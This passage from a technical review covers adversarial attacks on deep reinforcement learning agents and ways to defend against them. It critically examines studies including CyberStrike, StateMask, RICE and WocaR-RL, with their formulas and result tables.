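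### How far exact checks reach

The number of states multiplies with each new feature, and the computer soon runs out of memory. The documentation for *COOL-MC*, the program that Gross and colleagues extended, describes a grid with moving obstacles whose full decision process had 1,077,628 states and about 119 million transitions, too many for the developers' machine. A trained policy reached 100,000 of those states, and the program built the resulting chain in 96 seconds and checked it in less than 3. Gross (2026) later used *COOL-MC* on an agent that plans the maintenance of three bridges. The full model had 156,579 states, and the chain for the most demanding question had 27,856.

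A worst-case check under attack loses some of this saving because it has to follow several actions from each state. Gross also notes that the program needs discrete states and actions and a policy without memory. To analyse the Atari game Freeway, Gross and colleagues had to use a version of the screen with far fewer pixels.

Statistical model checking is the usual way around these limits. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), it estimates the same probabilities from simulated runs and gives a statistical bound on the error. It doesn't need to store every state, but the developer has to decide how many runs are enough.

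### One false reading per game

*A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2025) describes CyberStrike as a network-defence game, but the agent plays the intruder. It controls four blue hackers and has to disable one target among eight red nodes. Two of the other nodes defend the target, and the remaining five defend those two, directly or indirectly. A hacker that attacks a node with a working defender is out for the rest of the game. At the start, the agent doesn't know which nodes defend which. One hacker can safely eavesdrop on a node to learn its defenders, so the best strategy is to eavesdrop first, then hack the undefended nodes and work inwards to the target.

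The agent receives 100 numbers at each step. Of these, 64 describe the defence network, one for every pairing of red nodes, and the other 36 describe the nodes themselves, for instance whether they still work. Each of the four hackers can attack one of the eight red nodes or none, which gives 9⁴ = 6,561 joint actions.

Bissey and colleagues trained agents with DQN and with A2C, a close relative of A3C, until they won 90% of games at the hardest level. They then froze the policies and recorded 10,000 steps of play, with 5% of the actions chosen at random for variety. At each recorded step, they attacked the 100 components one at a time, so that each attack could pass for a faulty sensor, for a total of a million attempts. They used FGSM to push the agent towards a chosen action and allowed only false observations that could occur in the game.

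Many such changes have no effect on the agent. If it picked the same action as before, Bissey and colleagues discarded the attack. If the action changed, they simulated the rest of the game without further attacks and compared the ending with that of the unattacked game. They write the impact of one attack on some property *P* of the ending, such as the number of surviving red nodes, as

$$\text{impact}=\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(P(s_t,I_t,o_t),\;P(s_t,I_t,s_t)\big)\big]$$

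Here *s* is the true state at step *t*, *I* is information hidden from the agent, and *o* is the false observation. The agent sees the true state in the second term. The function *D* compares the two endings, and the average is over all pairs of attacked and unattacked rollouts.

If *D* is subtraction, the impact is the difference between the two averages, and its sign shows whether the attack helped or hurt. Bissey and colleagues also suggest a version that equals 1 when the endings differ and 0 when they match. This version can mislead when the game involves chance. If an agent wins 90% of the time, two independent unattacked games have different results with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so an attack that does nothing would score 0.18.

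The simulations take on the order of *L* × *N* steps, where *N* is the number of attacks that change the action and *L* is the average number of steps left to play. If all million attacks passed the filter with 15 steps left, one rollout of each would take 15 million steps. To save time, Bissey and colleagues simulate only a sample of the attacks, drawn so that every group of interest still has enough members. Testing combinations takes far more simulation, because a 20-step game has 2,000 possible single attacks but 1.9 million pairs of attacks at different steps.

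### The 3:2 link

Bissey and colleagues ranked the components of one DQN agent's observation by how many more red nodes survived, on average, after an attack. Eight of the ten most damaging components belong to the defence network, and they conclude that an attacker should target the agent's observation of that network. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because 64 of the 100 components belong to the defence network. Ten components drawn at random would include eight or more of them about 23% of the time.

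The top-ranked component is more informative. It records whether node R3 defends node R2, and this 3:2 link is one of only eight real links in the network. An agent that can't see the link may send a hacker against R2 while R3 still protects it, and lose the hacker.

Falsifying this link at step 0 or 1 helped the agent, and fewer red nodes survived than without the attack. From step 2 onwards it hurt the agent, most of all at steps 10 and 15, in the middle of the game. Bissey and colleagues attribute the reversal to how an induced action influences the agent's later behaviour. A simpler reason may be that the agent doesn't know any links at the start, so the only way to falsify the entry for 3:2 is to show that R3 defends R2, which is true. The attacker would then be giving the agent information that it normally has to spend time eavesdropping for. Once the agent has learned the link, the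 same attack hides it. Gross and colleagues' property impact would not have shown this reversal, because it uses an absolute difference, which counts help as harm.

Bissey and colleagues ran rollouts only for attacks that changed the action, and their description suggests that they averaged over those attacks alone. If so, the ranking measures only part of an attack's expected damage, because it leaves out the attack's success rate, one of the three factors in the table of invented states.

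Bissey and colleagues also looked for regions of weak states. They took the activations of the policy's last hidden layer at each recorded step and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar high-dimensional data points close together. Attacks seldom changed the number of surviving red nodes in a dense region of the map, but did so more often in sparse regions. They suggest that the policy had less training in the sparse regions' states.

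This explanation is plausible but untested. The map shows where the finished policy goes, not where it trained, and t-SNE can distort how dense a region looks. The dense region might also contain games the agent had practically won, where no single mistake could matter much. Counting visits to similar states during training would help separate these explanations. If the link is real, the states that most need hardening are also rare in ordinary episodes.

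### Attacks computed on another agent

An attacker who can't inspect an agent may train a substitute, compute attacks on it and hope that they also work on the original. Bissey and colleagues tested this with three A2C agents and two DQN agents, most of which had trained with some randomness in how well hacks work. They tried to make the attacked agent either do nothing or take whichever action the substitute had used far more often in lost games than in won ones.

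How often an attack changed the action depended mainly on the agent under attack. For each A2C agent, the rate was roughly the same whichever agent the attack came from. This may be because an attack changes only one component of the observation, and that component has few legal values, so attacks from different agents often produce the same false observation.

Inducing the intended action was harder. Attacks computed on a DQN agent itself succeeded 45.8% of the time for one of the two agents and 2.3% for the other, and attacks computed on other agents never succeeded. This suggests that the DQN agents resist attacks computed on other agents, but the choice of target action may explain part of the result. Each substitute agent had a different losing action, and one agent's typical losing action may be one that a DQN agent never takes under any observation.

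Other studies also found that transfer varies a lot. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), attacks carried over from one DQN agent to another, but the two had similar networks and had learned from the same recorded experience. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* reports that attacks on Atari agents were less effective when the substitute had trained with a different algorithm, though they still lowered scores considerably in most games.

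The most lopsided figures come from the one-legged robot Hopper. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), 98% of the false states computed on a PPO agent and 97% of those computed on a TRPO agent also worked against an A2C agent. Only 13% of those computed on the A2C agent and 23% of those computed on the TRPO agent worked against the PPO agent. A developer therefore can't infer that a policy is safe when attacks fail to transfer to or from it in one pairing.

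### Weaknesses that retraining can and can't remove

Bissey and colleagues diagnose weaknesses but don't harden any agent against them. They write that the dependence on timing and on particular inputs implies that protective training methods exist, and they leave finding them to future research.

Retraining can't fully fix every weakness the attacks exposed. When an attacker hides the 3:2 link, the agent sees what could well be a genuine position in which it hasn't yet discovered who defends R2. Because its network has no memory, the agent can't notice that the link was visible a step earlier, and retraining can't teach it to tell the two positions apart. At best, the agent could learn to be more cautious, for example by eavesdropping on R2 again before attacking it, but this would take extra time in games where nobody interferes. Giving the policy a memory would probably help more than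 retraining the same network.

Other false readings shouldn't matter to a competent player. Bissey and colleagues give the example of a changed link between two nodes when the agent has already disabled one of them. If the policy reacts to this, it has learned something wrong, and further training on such readings could correct it. The published ranking combines these mistakes with readings that would deceive anyone. If it separated them, the developer would know which weaknesses to fix by retraining and which to handle by other means, such as a second sensor.

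### Many candidates, few rollouts

Each rollout contains only one attack, so the rollouts would miss the best strategy in Yu and colleagues' three-choice example, which needs two reversals. Gross and colleagues' worst-case check covers such sequences because it can choose a different change in every state, although it still changes only one feature.

Chance creates a problem even for single attacks. Ranking 100 components by noisy averages tends to put the luckiest ones at the top. Statisticians call this the winner's curse: as Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, put it, the observed performance of the winner is biased upwards. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average size of the bias when all the candidates' errors are independent:

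$$\text{overstatement}=(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects and *h*² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The factor κ is how many standard deviations above the mean the largest of *K* random draws is expected to be, which is about 2.5 for 100 candidates with normally distributed effects.

Suppose the true effects of the 100 components have a standard deviation of 0.3 red nodes and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.4. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of 0.5, and *h*² is 0.36. On average, the top-ranked component appears to save 1.25 more red nodes than a typical component but actually saves only 0.45 more. Quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the standard deviation of the measurement errors. The overstatement then falls from 0.80 to 0.28, and the top-ranked component's true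 effect rises to 0.63 because the ranking is more accurate.

A standard inequality shows how many rollouts a given accuracy requires. In the form that *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) uses for evaluating neural policies, the average of *n* independent runs with results between *a* and *b* misses the true value by ε or more with probability at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

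The number of surviving red nodes lies between 0 and 8, and estimating its average for one attack to within half a node with 95% confidence takes 473 rollouts. Estimating the averages for all 100 components with 95% confidence overall takes 1,062 rollouts per component, or about 106,000 in total. Doing the same for each of the million attacks would take more than two billion. Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative counts, so fewer rollouts may be enough, but the difference in scale explains why it is practical to rank components but not individual state-action pairs.

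The results for single time steps lie in between. Every game that reaches step 15 contributes at least 16 recorded steps, so the 10,000 steps contain at most 625 visits to step 15. The filter removes some of those. Bissey and colleagues don't state how many rollouts they ran for each attack. The general pattern of early help and later harm may well be sound, but the exact peaks at steps 10 and 15 could be partly due to chance.

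A developer can fix this by ranking all candidates with a few rollouts each, keeping the top 20, and estimating their damage again using only fresh rollouts. Using the same random draws for the attacked and unattacked versions of a game also removes some of the noise. CyberStrike may be small enough for an exact check. Each of its twelve nodes works or doesn't, and the agent knows or doesn't know each of eight links, which makes about a million combinations. A fixed policy would visit only some of them. If the success rates of hacks are fixed, a developer might be able to use Gross and colleagues' method to check how accurate the simulated ranking is.

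### From the game to a real network

Fresh rollouts can't correct an error in the simulator. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop with 25 specialists, describes two gaps between simulation and reality. The virtualisation gap covers differences in the network, its users and its attackers, and the modelling gap covers how the developer turns events into observations, actions, rewards and time steps. CyberStrike has both gaps. Events on a real network happen concurrently and without a common clock, so "step 10" has no obvious counterpart, and a real intruder doesn't receive a table of 64 possible defence links.

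Small modelling choices can have large effects. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained agents to defend MiniCAGE, a simulated company network with 13 computers, where the best possible score is 0. Agents trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 on average in that order, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained only against an intruder heading straight for the critical server scored −19.0 against it, but −104.1 against one that tried to take over the whole network on the way.

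McFadden and colleagues also reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found that 40.9% used at least partly oversimplified environments and that two thirds did not adequately address the differences between training runs. The CyberStrike ranking shares the second weakness because it describes a single DQN agent. A second agent from the same training program might depend on a different link, so the list of weak inputs could be out of date after every retraining.

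*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) notes that most studies it found tested their agents only in simulators, often because the simulators are too abstract for the agents to transfer. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which success rates were as low as 66% when policies moved from simulation to emulation, which runs real software on virtual machines. Emulation is too slow for a million attacks, but a developer could use it to repeat the 20 that did the most damage in simulation. An attack that fails in emulation may depend on a quirk of the simulator, in which case retraining against it would waste effort on a state that no real attacker can exploit.

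## StateMask and RICE: retraining from the steps that decide the outcome

The CyberStrike experiments needed a separate set of rollouts for every attack. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces these with a single training run. It trains a second network, the mask network, which chooses at each step between the agent's normal action and a random one. The goal is to randomise as many steps as possible without changing the agent's return, and the steps that are not randomised are the critical ones.

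### Training the mask

The mask network sees the state *s* and outputs 0, which keeps the agent's action, or 1, which replaces it with a random different one. If π is the agent's policy and π with the subscript *m* is the same policy under the mask, the objective is

$$\min_m\;\big|J(\pi_m)-J(\pi)\big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[m(s)]\ge c$$

The constraint sets a minimum share of masked steps, because otherwise a mask that never masks a step would be a perfect solution. The absolute value is needed because random actions can also raise the return in states where the agent plays badly.

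The absolute value makes training harder. A simple rule would raise the masked return when it is too low and lower it when it is too high, but this can overshoot back and forth forever. Cheng and colleagues therefore limit each update so that the gap between the masked and normal returns can't grow. If the agent normally earns 100 and the masked agent earns 90, the next update should leave the masked return between 90 and 110.

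StateMask first estimates the agent's normal return from 500 episodes. It then runs the masked agent for a batch of steps and records the states, the mask's decisions and the rewards. PPO raises the probability of decisions that led to better results, with an optional bonus for masking. A multiplier λ rises when the masked return nears its upper limit, and once λ exceeds 1, the updates push the return down instead of up. After many rounds, a step's importance is the probability that the mask network leaves it alone.

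Across ten games, the masked agent's return differed from the normal one by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most, in the card game DouDizhu. This doesn't prove much by itself, since a mask that did nothing would score 0%, and in five of the games the bonus for masking was set to zero. The better evidence is a fidelity test on 500 recorded episodes per agent. It takes the 10% to 40% of steps that a method ranks highest, finds the longest unbroken run among them, replays the episode up to that point, forces random actions during the run, and lets the agent finish. The score is

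$$\text{fidelity}=\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}-\log\frac{l}{L}$$

where *d* is the change in reward, *d*<sub>max</sub> the largest possible change, *l* the length of the run and *L* the length of the episode. A run that covers 5% of the episode and changes the reward by half the maximum scores log 10, and so does a run that covers 1% and changes it by a tenth.

StateMask beat three older methods in all ten games. Value-max ranks states by their value, LazyMDP ranks them by the gap between the best and the average Q-value, and EDGE fits a statistical model to recorded episodes. The comparison somewhat favours StateMask, because the test forces random actions and StateMask is the only one of the four that trained on them.

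Cheng and colleagues also note that the network can miss critical steps whose effects on the return cancel out. For example, if randomising one good move lowers the return by 0.3 points and randomising one habitual mistake raises it by 0.3, a mask that covers both leaves the return unchanged, so the network may mark neither step as critical.

### Attacks and repairs at the marked steps

To see whether the marked steps are useful to an attacker, Cheng and colleagues attacked each agent at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. These are the changes in the agent's win rate, in percentage points:

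| Game | Value-max | EDGE | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.4 | −63.0 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −14.8 | −2.6 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −26.3 | −33.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| Breakthrough | −18.0 | −6.5 | −18.9 | −88.7 |
| DouDizhu | −18.6 | −0.3 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −77.3 | −70.0 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

Value-max had almost no effect in Pong, perhaps because a high value there often means the point is already won. The choice of steps matters less when the attacker can attack more often. With attacks on 30% of steps, all four methods cut the StarCraft II win rate by 97 percentage points, and Value-max matched StateMask in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a contest between two simulated humanoids.

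To repair an agent, Cheng and colleagues replayed episodes to the start of the critical run and continued training from there to the end of the game. Well-trained agents gained only 1.87 points in Pong, 2.42 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 0.47 in DouDizhu. Half-trained agents gained far more, but for some of them the method of choosing states hardly mattered. In Breakthrough, a board game, the win rate rose by 69.0 points with StateMask's states and by 65.8 to 68.8 with states chosen by the other methods. Most of that gain may have come from further training. The StateMask experiments don't include a comparison with ordinary training or with restarts from random states, either of which would have shown whether it did.

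### RICE step by step

Much the same group supplied both comparisons a year later, when Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, turned the repair into a method of its own. They begin by simplifying the mask. They assume that in every state a random action is, on average, no better than following the policy. The performance difference lemma then implies that masking can't raise the return, because every masked step contributes an average advantage of zero or less. The absolute value becomes unnecessary, and the mask network can just maximise an ordinary reward with a bonus α for each masked step:

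$$R'(s_t,a_t)=R(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,m(s_t)$$

Standard PPO can train this network, and it took about 17% less time than StateMask's procedure. Retraining then repeats these steps:

1. With probability *p*, run the original policy for one episode, use the mask to find the single most critical state in it, and reset the simulator to that state. Otherwise, start from a normal starting state.
2. Let the agent play on from there.
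3. Add an exploration bonus to each reward. One network with fixed random weights turns each new state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The bonus is proportional to the squared prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent revisits them.
4. Update the policy with PPO, and update the predicting network.

The normal starts keep the agent from specialising in the critical states, and the bonus encourages it to try alternatives to the behaviour that got it stuck.

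The simplifying assumption is most likely to fail where the agent makes mistakes, since a random action may be better there. The StateMask paper tested this kind of objective on half-trained agents, under the name PPOMask. In Breakthrough, the masked agent's return was off by 28.57%, compared with 12.89% for StateMask, and PPOMask's fidelity scores were poor in all four games tested. Cheng and colleagues explained that the mask could win more games by randomising the steps where the agent went wrong. Such a mask hides the states that most need retraining. In the RICE experiments, the two masks had similar fidelity and retraining from either gave almost the same results, so the problem seems to have been minor for those agents.

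### The bound on what remains to be gained

Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for restarting from critical states. It adapts a bound by Kakade and Langford on how far the retrained policy π′ can fall short of the best policy π\*, starting from the normal distribution ρ. With the mixing constant written out, the bound is

$$V^{\pi^*}(\rho)-V^{\pi'}(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{\beta(1-\gamma)^2}\left\|\frac{d_\rho^{\pi^*}}{d_\rho^{\hat\pi}}\right\|_\infty$$

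Here β is the share of critical states among the starting states. The theorem assumes that training has converged, meaning that switching to the best action for one step would gain less than ε on average. The last factor is the worst-case visit ratio from Kakade and Langford's bound, applied to the best policy and the critical sample. The proof applies the performance difference lemma to π\* and π′, then replaces the best policy's visits with the retrained policy's visits, which introduces this ratio as a factor.

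To conclude that critical states are better than randomly chosen ones, Cheng and colleagues make two further assumptions. They assume that the original policy already reaches every state that the best policy visits, and that a policy with a higher return always has a smaller ratio. They also argue that choosing states with the mask is equivalent to sampling them from a better policy, π̂.

The assumption about returns does not always hold. Suppose the best route to a goal goes left and earns a return of 1, while a safe route to the right earns 0.8. A clumsy policy that goes left half the time and earns 0.4 on average still visits the states on the best route. A policy that always goes right earns twice as much but never visits those states, so its ratio is infinite. Cheng and colleagues check the assumption only in a problem with two states.

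The equivalence with a better policy is also doubtful. The proof requires a weight that depends on both the state and the action, but the mask network takes only the state as input. Weighting states alone changes how often each state appears but not the policy's action probabilities, so the "better" policy would be the same as the original.

The bound also does not explain the mixture. It gets tighter as β grows and is tightest at β = 1, where every episode starts from a critical state, but that setting worked badly in the experiments.

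### Results by environment

Cheng and colleagues tested four simulated robots and four applications. The network defender is the winning entry from CAGE Challenge 2, a cyber-defence competition. The selfish miner decides when to withhold new blocks from a blockchain, the driving agent must cross traffic, and the malware agent modifies malicious files to evade a detector. "Critical only" is StateMask's repair method, and JSRL lets the old policy start each episode before a new policy takes over. The column for random states shows results for RICE with only the choice of restart states made random.

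| Task | Before | Plain PPO | JSRL | Critical only | RICE, random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,635 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,964 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.23 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,128 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Selfish mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.88 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
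| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −22.97 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.26 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware (% evading) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 43.1 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

RICE performed best in every environment, but on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah plain fine-tuning achieved most of the same gain. Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that these robots need precise movements at nearly every step, so masking cannot easily single out a few critical ones. The applications give stronger evidence for restarting from critical states. In network defence, doing so improved the agent, while restarting from random states made it worse. The malware results are noisier, with standard deviations of 7 to 9 points.

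In one driving episode, the mask marked the moment when the car changed lanes into the path of another vehicle, well before the collision. After retraining, the car avoided the collision by taking a different path.

Cheng and colleagues also varied *p*, the probability that training starts from a critical state. Values of 0.25 and 0.5 generally worked best, and both extremes did poorly. A case study of one malware agent shows why. The agent evaded the detector 33.8% of the time at first and 38.8% after ordinary further training. After training only from critical states, it succeeded 50.8% of the time when tested from those states, but only 36.2% when tested from normal starts. Training from a mix of normal and critical starts gave 58.4% when tested from normal starts, and adding the exploration bonus raised this to 68.2%.

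The mask also helped with debugging. The malware agent often repeated the same modification several times in a row and received a similar reward each time, yet the mask rated only the first repetition as important. This led Cheng and colleagues to a flaw in the reward, which compared each new file with the original file instead of the previous version. They corrected this, scaled up the small intermediate rewards, and trained a new agent, which evaded the detector 72.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% under the old reward. Fixing the reward helped more than RICE had in the main experiments.

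### Why resetting takes a simulator

To restart an episode in the middle, a developer has to restore everything that affects what happens next, such as the speed of every joint or the positions of other cars. The agent's observations may not include all of this. A single Pong image, for example, doesn't show which way the ball is moving. When Tan and colleagues ran RICE for comparison, they could use a built-in function to restore Pong, but they had to write their own for the robots.

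Outside a simulator, repeating the same actions may not lead back to the same state, because chance events intervene. Cheng and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to reach the critical state through intermediate goals. A real car would still have to approach a near-collision repeatedly, and training the mask requires random actions, which would be unsafe on a real road.

RICE also depends on which states the original policy has visited. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The original agent had never got far from its starting point, so RICE had no useful states to restart from and did no better than its exploration bonus alone.

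### Higher return is not robustness

Neither StateMask nor RICE attacks an agent again after retraining it. The figures measure only clean performance, which can improve even as an agent becomes easier to attack. For instance, a car that learns to drive through narrower gaps arrives sooner but has less room for error if a reading is false. The network defender does face an attacker, but only one scripted intruder, and the MiniCAGE results above showed how badly a defender can do against an intruder it hasn't trained with.

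The masks also find critical states, which may not be vulnerable, and replacing actions at random is a weak attack. A developer could instead train the mask with a real attack in place of the random action. The mask network would then learn when to let the attack through, and the steps where it had to block the attack would be vulnerable to that attacker. This would take more computation, since the developer would have to compute a false observation at many training steps.

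RICE's restarts could serve the same purpose if the agent trained from the critical states while under attack. The method would then be a form of adversarial training that concentrates on a few states. Cheng and colleagues mention another reason to filter the list. The agent may already have learned the best action in a critical state, so further practice there achieves little.

### Successors

*UTILITY* (Liu and Zhu, 2025) explains an agent's shortcomings at two levels and uses the explanation to improve the agent. According to Tan and colleagues, the method reshapes the reward and keeps the agent away from misleading state-action pairs.

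*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) gives each of several agents its own mask network and lets the agents share the states they have already masked. Random actions at the marked steps lowered reward by 15% to 16%, compared with about 12% for StateMask. These results may be unreliable. The paper reports a Pong reward of 22.5, although a player wins at 21 points, gives StateMask the same agreement score of 0.78 in all four environments, and describes the largest drop in reward as the smallest.

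Tan and colleagues' method, ULTRA, uses the language model GPT-4o instead of a mask network to pick out the critical states from text descriptions of recorded episodes. GPT-4o also suggests better actions for those states and rates what the agent does there, and these ratings serve as extra rewards. On Hopper, the full method reached 3,987, compared with 3,756 for RICE and 3,572 for the original agent. In Pong, the average result rose from 0.3 to 0.8, while RICE left it at 0.3.

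Most of this improvement comes from changes other than the choice of states. When Tan and colleagues kept RICE's exploration bonus and used the language model only to choose the states, the Hopper score rose from 3,756 to 3,789, a gain of less than one standard deviation. The model's rewards and suggested actions account for much of the rest. For Pong, the prompt also described how the paddle meets the ball and which situations to treat as critical, so the people who wrote the prompt supplied part of the diagnosis.

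Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, apply the idea to language models that use tools over several turns. They ask which of the model's responses is worth training, and they separate the effect of a response from the luck of what follows. For a reward *z*, a situation *x* and an action *a*,

$$\mathrm{Var}(z\mid x)=\mathrm{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[z\mid x,a]\big)+\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}(z\mid x,a)\big]$$

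The first term on the right measures how much the choice of action matters, and the second measures later randomness. Suppose a model picks two responses equally often. If one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, the first term is 0.16 and the second is 0.09. If both succeed half the time, the terms are 0 and 0.25. The total is 0.25 either way, so a developer who looks only for mixed results can't tell the two situations apart. Chen and colleagues estimate the terms by sampling several responses to the same situation and several continuations of each response. They also require that some response does better than the model's usual one, which excludes critical states that the agent has already mastered.

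Chen and colleagues tested this on tasks where the tool needed for the user's request becomes available one turn late. For the model Gemma, the test selected the response after the tool appears. Training that response raised accuracy from 14% to 28.3%, while training the earlier response lowered it to 9.5%. In tasks where the user leaves out a necessary detail, the test selected the response before the detail arrives. Training that response raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3%, compared with 44.5% for the later response. The test selected the better response in both tasks, but with two options per task, choosing at random would do the same one time in four. For another model, Nemotron, training the response before the missing tool appears raised accuracy by 4.4 points, although training that response had lowered Gemma's accuracy.

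## WocaR-RL: weighting robust training by the importance of each state

RICE gives an agent extra practice in critical states but never attacks it there. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which trains an agent to withstand attacks and concentrates that training on important states. It uses the policy network itself to work out what attacks could do, so it doesn't need to run an attacker during training.

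The WocaR-RL paper illustrates the problem with two routes home. Both are safe when nobody interferes, but one passes so close to a bomb that a tiny error is fatal. SA-PPO trains the network to choose similar actions for similar observations, which makes errors smaller but doesn't move the agent off the dangerous route. ATLA and PA-ATLA can teach it to take the other route, but they require training an attacker, which takes many additional episodes.

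### Which actions an attacker can induce

WocaR-RL starts with the set of actions that some admissible false observation would make the policy choose:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s,\pi)=\{a:\ \pi(\tilde s)=a\ \text{for some}\ \tilde s\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)$ contains every observation within distance ε of the true state. Nobody can try them all, so Liang and colleagues calculate bounds on the network's output. Interval bound propagation, the simplest technique, does this layer by layer. If a unit computes 2*x* − 3*y* and each input can change by up to 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.5. The next layer takes that range as its input, and so on to the last layer.

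Each action ends up with a lowest and a highest possible score. An action stays in the set if its highest score is above the lowest score of every other action. Suppose "up" scores between 0.6 and 0.9, "stay" between 0.4 and 0.7, and "down" between 0.1 and 0.3. An attacker may be able to induce "stay" but cannot induce "down".

The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the set may include actions that no false observation can induce, but it never omits an action that one can. The resulting estimate overstates an attack's damage rather than understating it.

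### The value under the worst attack

The next part is the worst-attack Bellman operator, which updates an estimate of the Q-values:

$$(\underline{\mathcal{T}}^{\pi}Q)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

This update uses the worst action that the attacker can induce in the next state *s′*, whereas an ordinary update would use the action that the policy prefers there. Applying it to two different estimates multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to a unique solution, the worst-attack Q-value. This is the expected return from taking *a* in *s* if the attacker induces the worst action it can at every later step.

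For the robot near the stairwell, sidestepping at X has a normal Q-value of 0.590. If an attacker can make the robot step into the stairwell at Y, the worst-attack Q-value of the sidestep is 0. If the attacker can also induce the sidestep, the worst-attack value of X is 0, compared with a normal value of 0.729. Training can then steer the robot away from X, although nothing goes wrong there without an attack. The same calculation would reveal the danger of the harmless-looking first choice in Yu and colleagues' three-choice example. But it assumes that the attacker can strike at every step, so it is too pessimistic for an attacker who can strike only twice.

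A separate network, the worst-attack critic, learns these values from steps the agent has already recorded. When actions are continuous, such as motor commands, an approximate minimum is found with 50 steps of gradient descent, which take 18% of the training time.

The policy then learns to prefer actions that do well both with and without an attack. The PPO version adds the worst-attack Q-value, multiplied by a constant κ, to each action's normal advantage. Liang and colleagues gradually raised κ from 0 to 0.8 on three simulated robots and from 0 to 0.5 on Ant.

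### The weight of a state

The last part is a smoothness penalty, which discourages the policy from changing its action under false observations:

$$\text{penalty}=\operatorname*{average}_{s}\Big[\,w(s)\cdot\max_{o\,\in\,\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)}D\big(\pi(o),\pi(s)\big)\Big]$$

$$w(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The average is over the recorded states, and *D* measures how far the false observation *o* shifts the action probabilities. SA-PPO uses the same penalty but weights every state equally. The gap resembles Lin and colleagues' rule for timing attacks, but it compares returns instead of the policy's preferences. The attack budget is the same in every state, whereas later methods such as VCAT adjust the strength of the attack.

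This penalty roughly combines the three factors from the table of invented states. The weight represents the return lost, the distance represents the attack's chance of success, and the average over recorded steps reflects how often the agent visits each state. But the steps are recorded in episodes without an attack, so a state like C, which the agent seldom enters unless an attacker steers it there, contributes too little to the penalty. The penalty can also be high where an attacker gains nothing, as when noise can only make the agent switch between two equally good actions, while a third action that no noise can induce would be fatal.

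PPO doesn't learn normal Q-values, so Liang and colleagues use a different weight for it, the state's normal value minus its lowest worst-attack Q-value. Here are both weights for two invented Pong states, assuming that the policy takes the best action:

| State | Normal Q-values | Q-gap weight | Lowest worst-attack Q-value | PPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball about to arrive | 0.80, 0.10, −0.90 | 1.70 | −0.90 | 1.70 |
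| Ball flying away | 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 | 0.02 | −0.80 | 1.40 |

The Q-gap gives the arriving ball 85 times as much weight as the departing one, while the PPO weight gives it only 1.2 times as much, because an attacker could still win the point after the ball comes back. The PPO weight measures how much the agent stands to lose from that state onwards, which can be a lot even when the current choice hardly matters.

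### Results on games and robots

Liang and colleagues tested the DQN version, which uses the Q-gap, on four Atari games. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 of its 255 brightness levels. RADIAL, one of the methods they compared it with, penalises the policy using similar bounds on the network's output. These are the average scores under PA-AD, the strongest attack they used:

| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | WocaR-DQN, no attack |
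|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.0 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 19.7 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 4.7 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 31.2 |
| BankHeist | 102 | 489 | 508 | 754 | 1,220 |
| RoadRunner | 203 | 5,516 | 1,290 | 8,239 | 44,156 |

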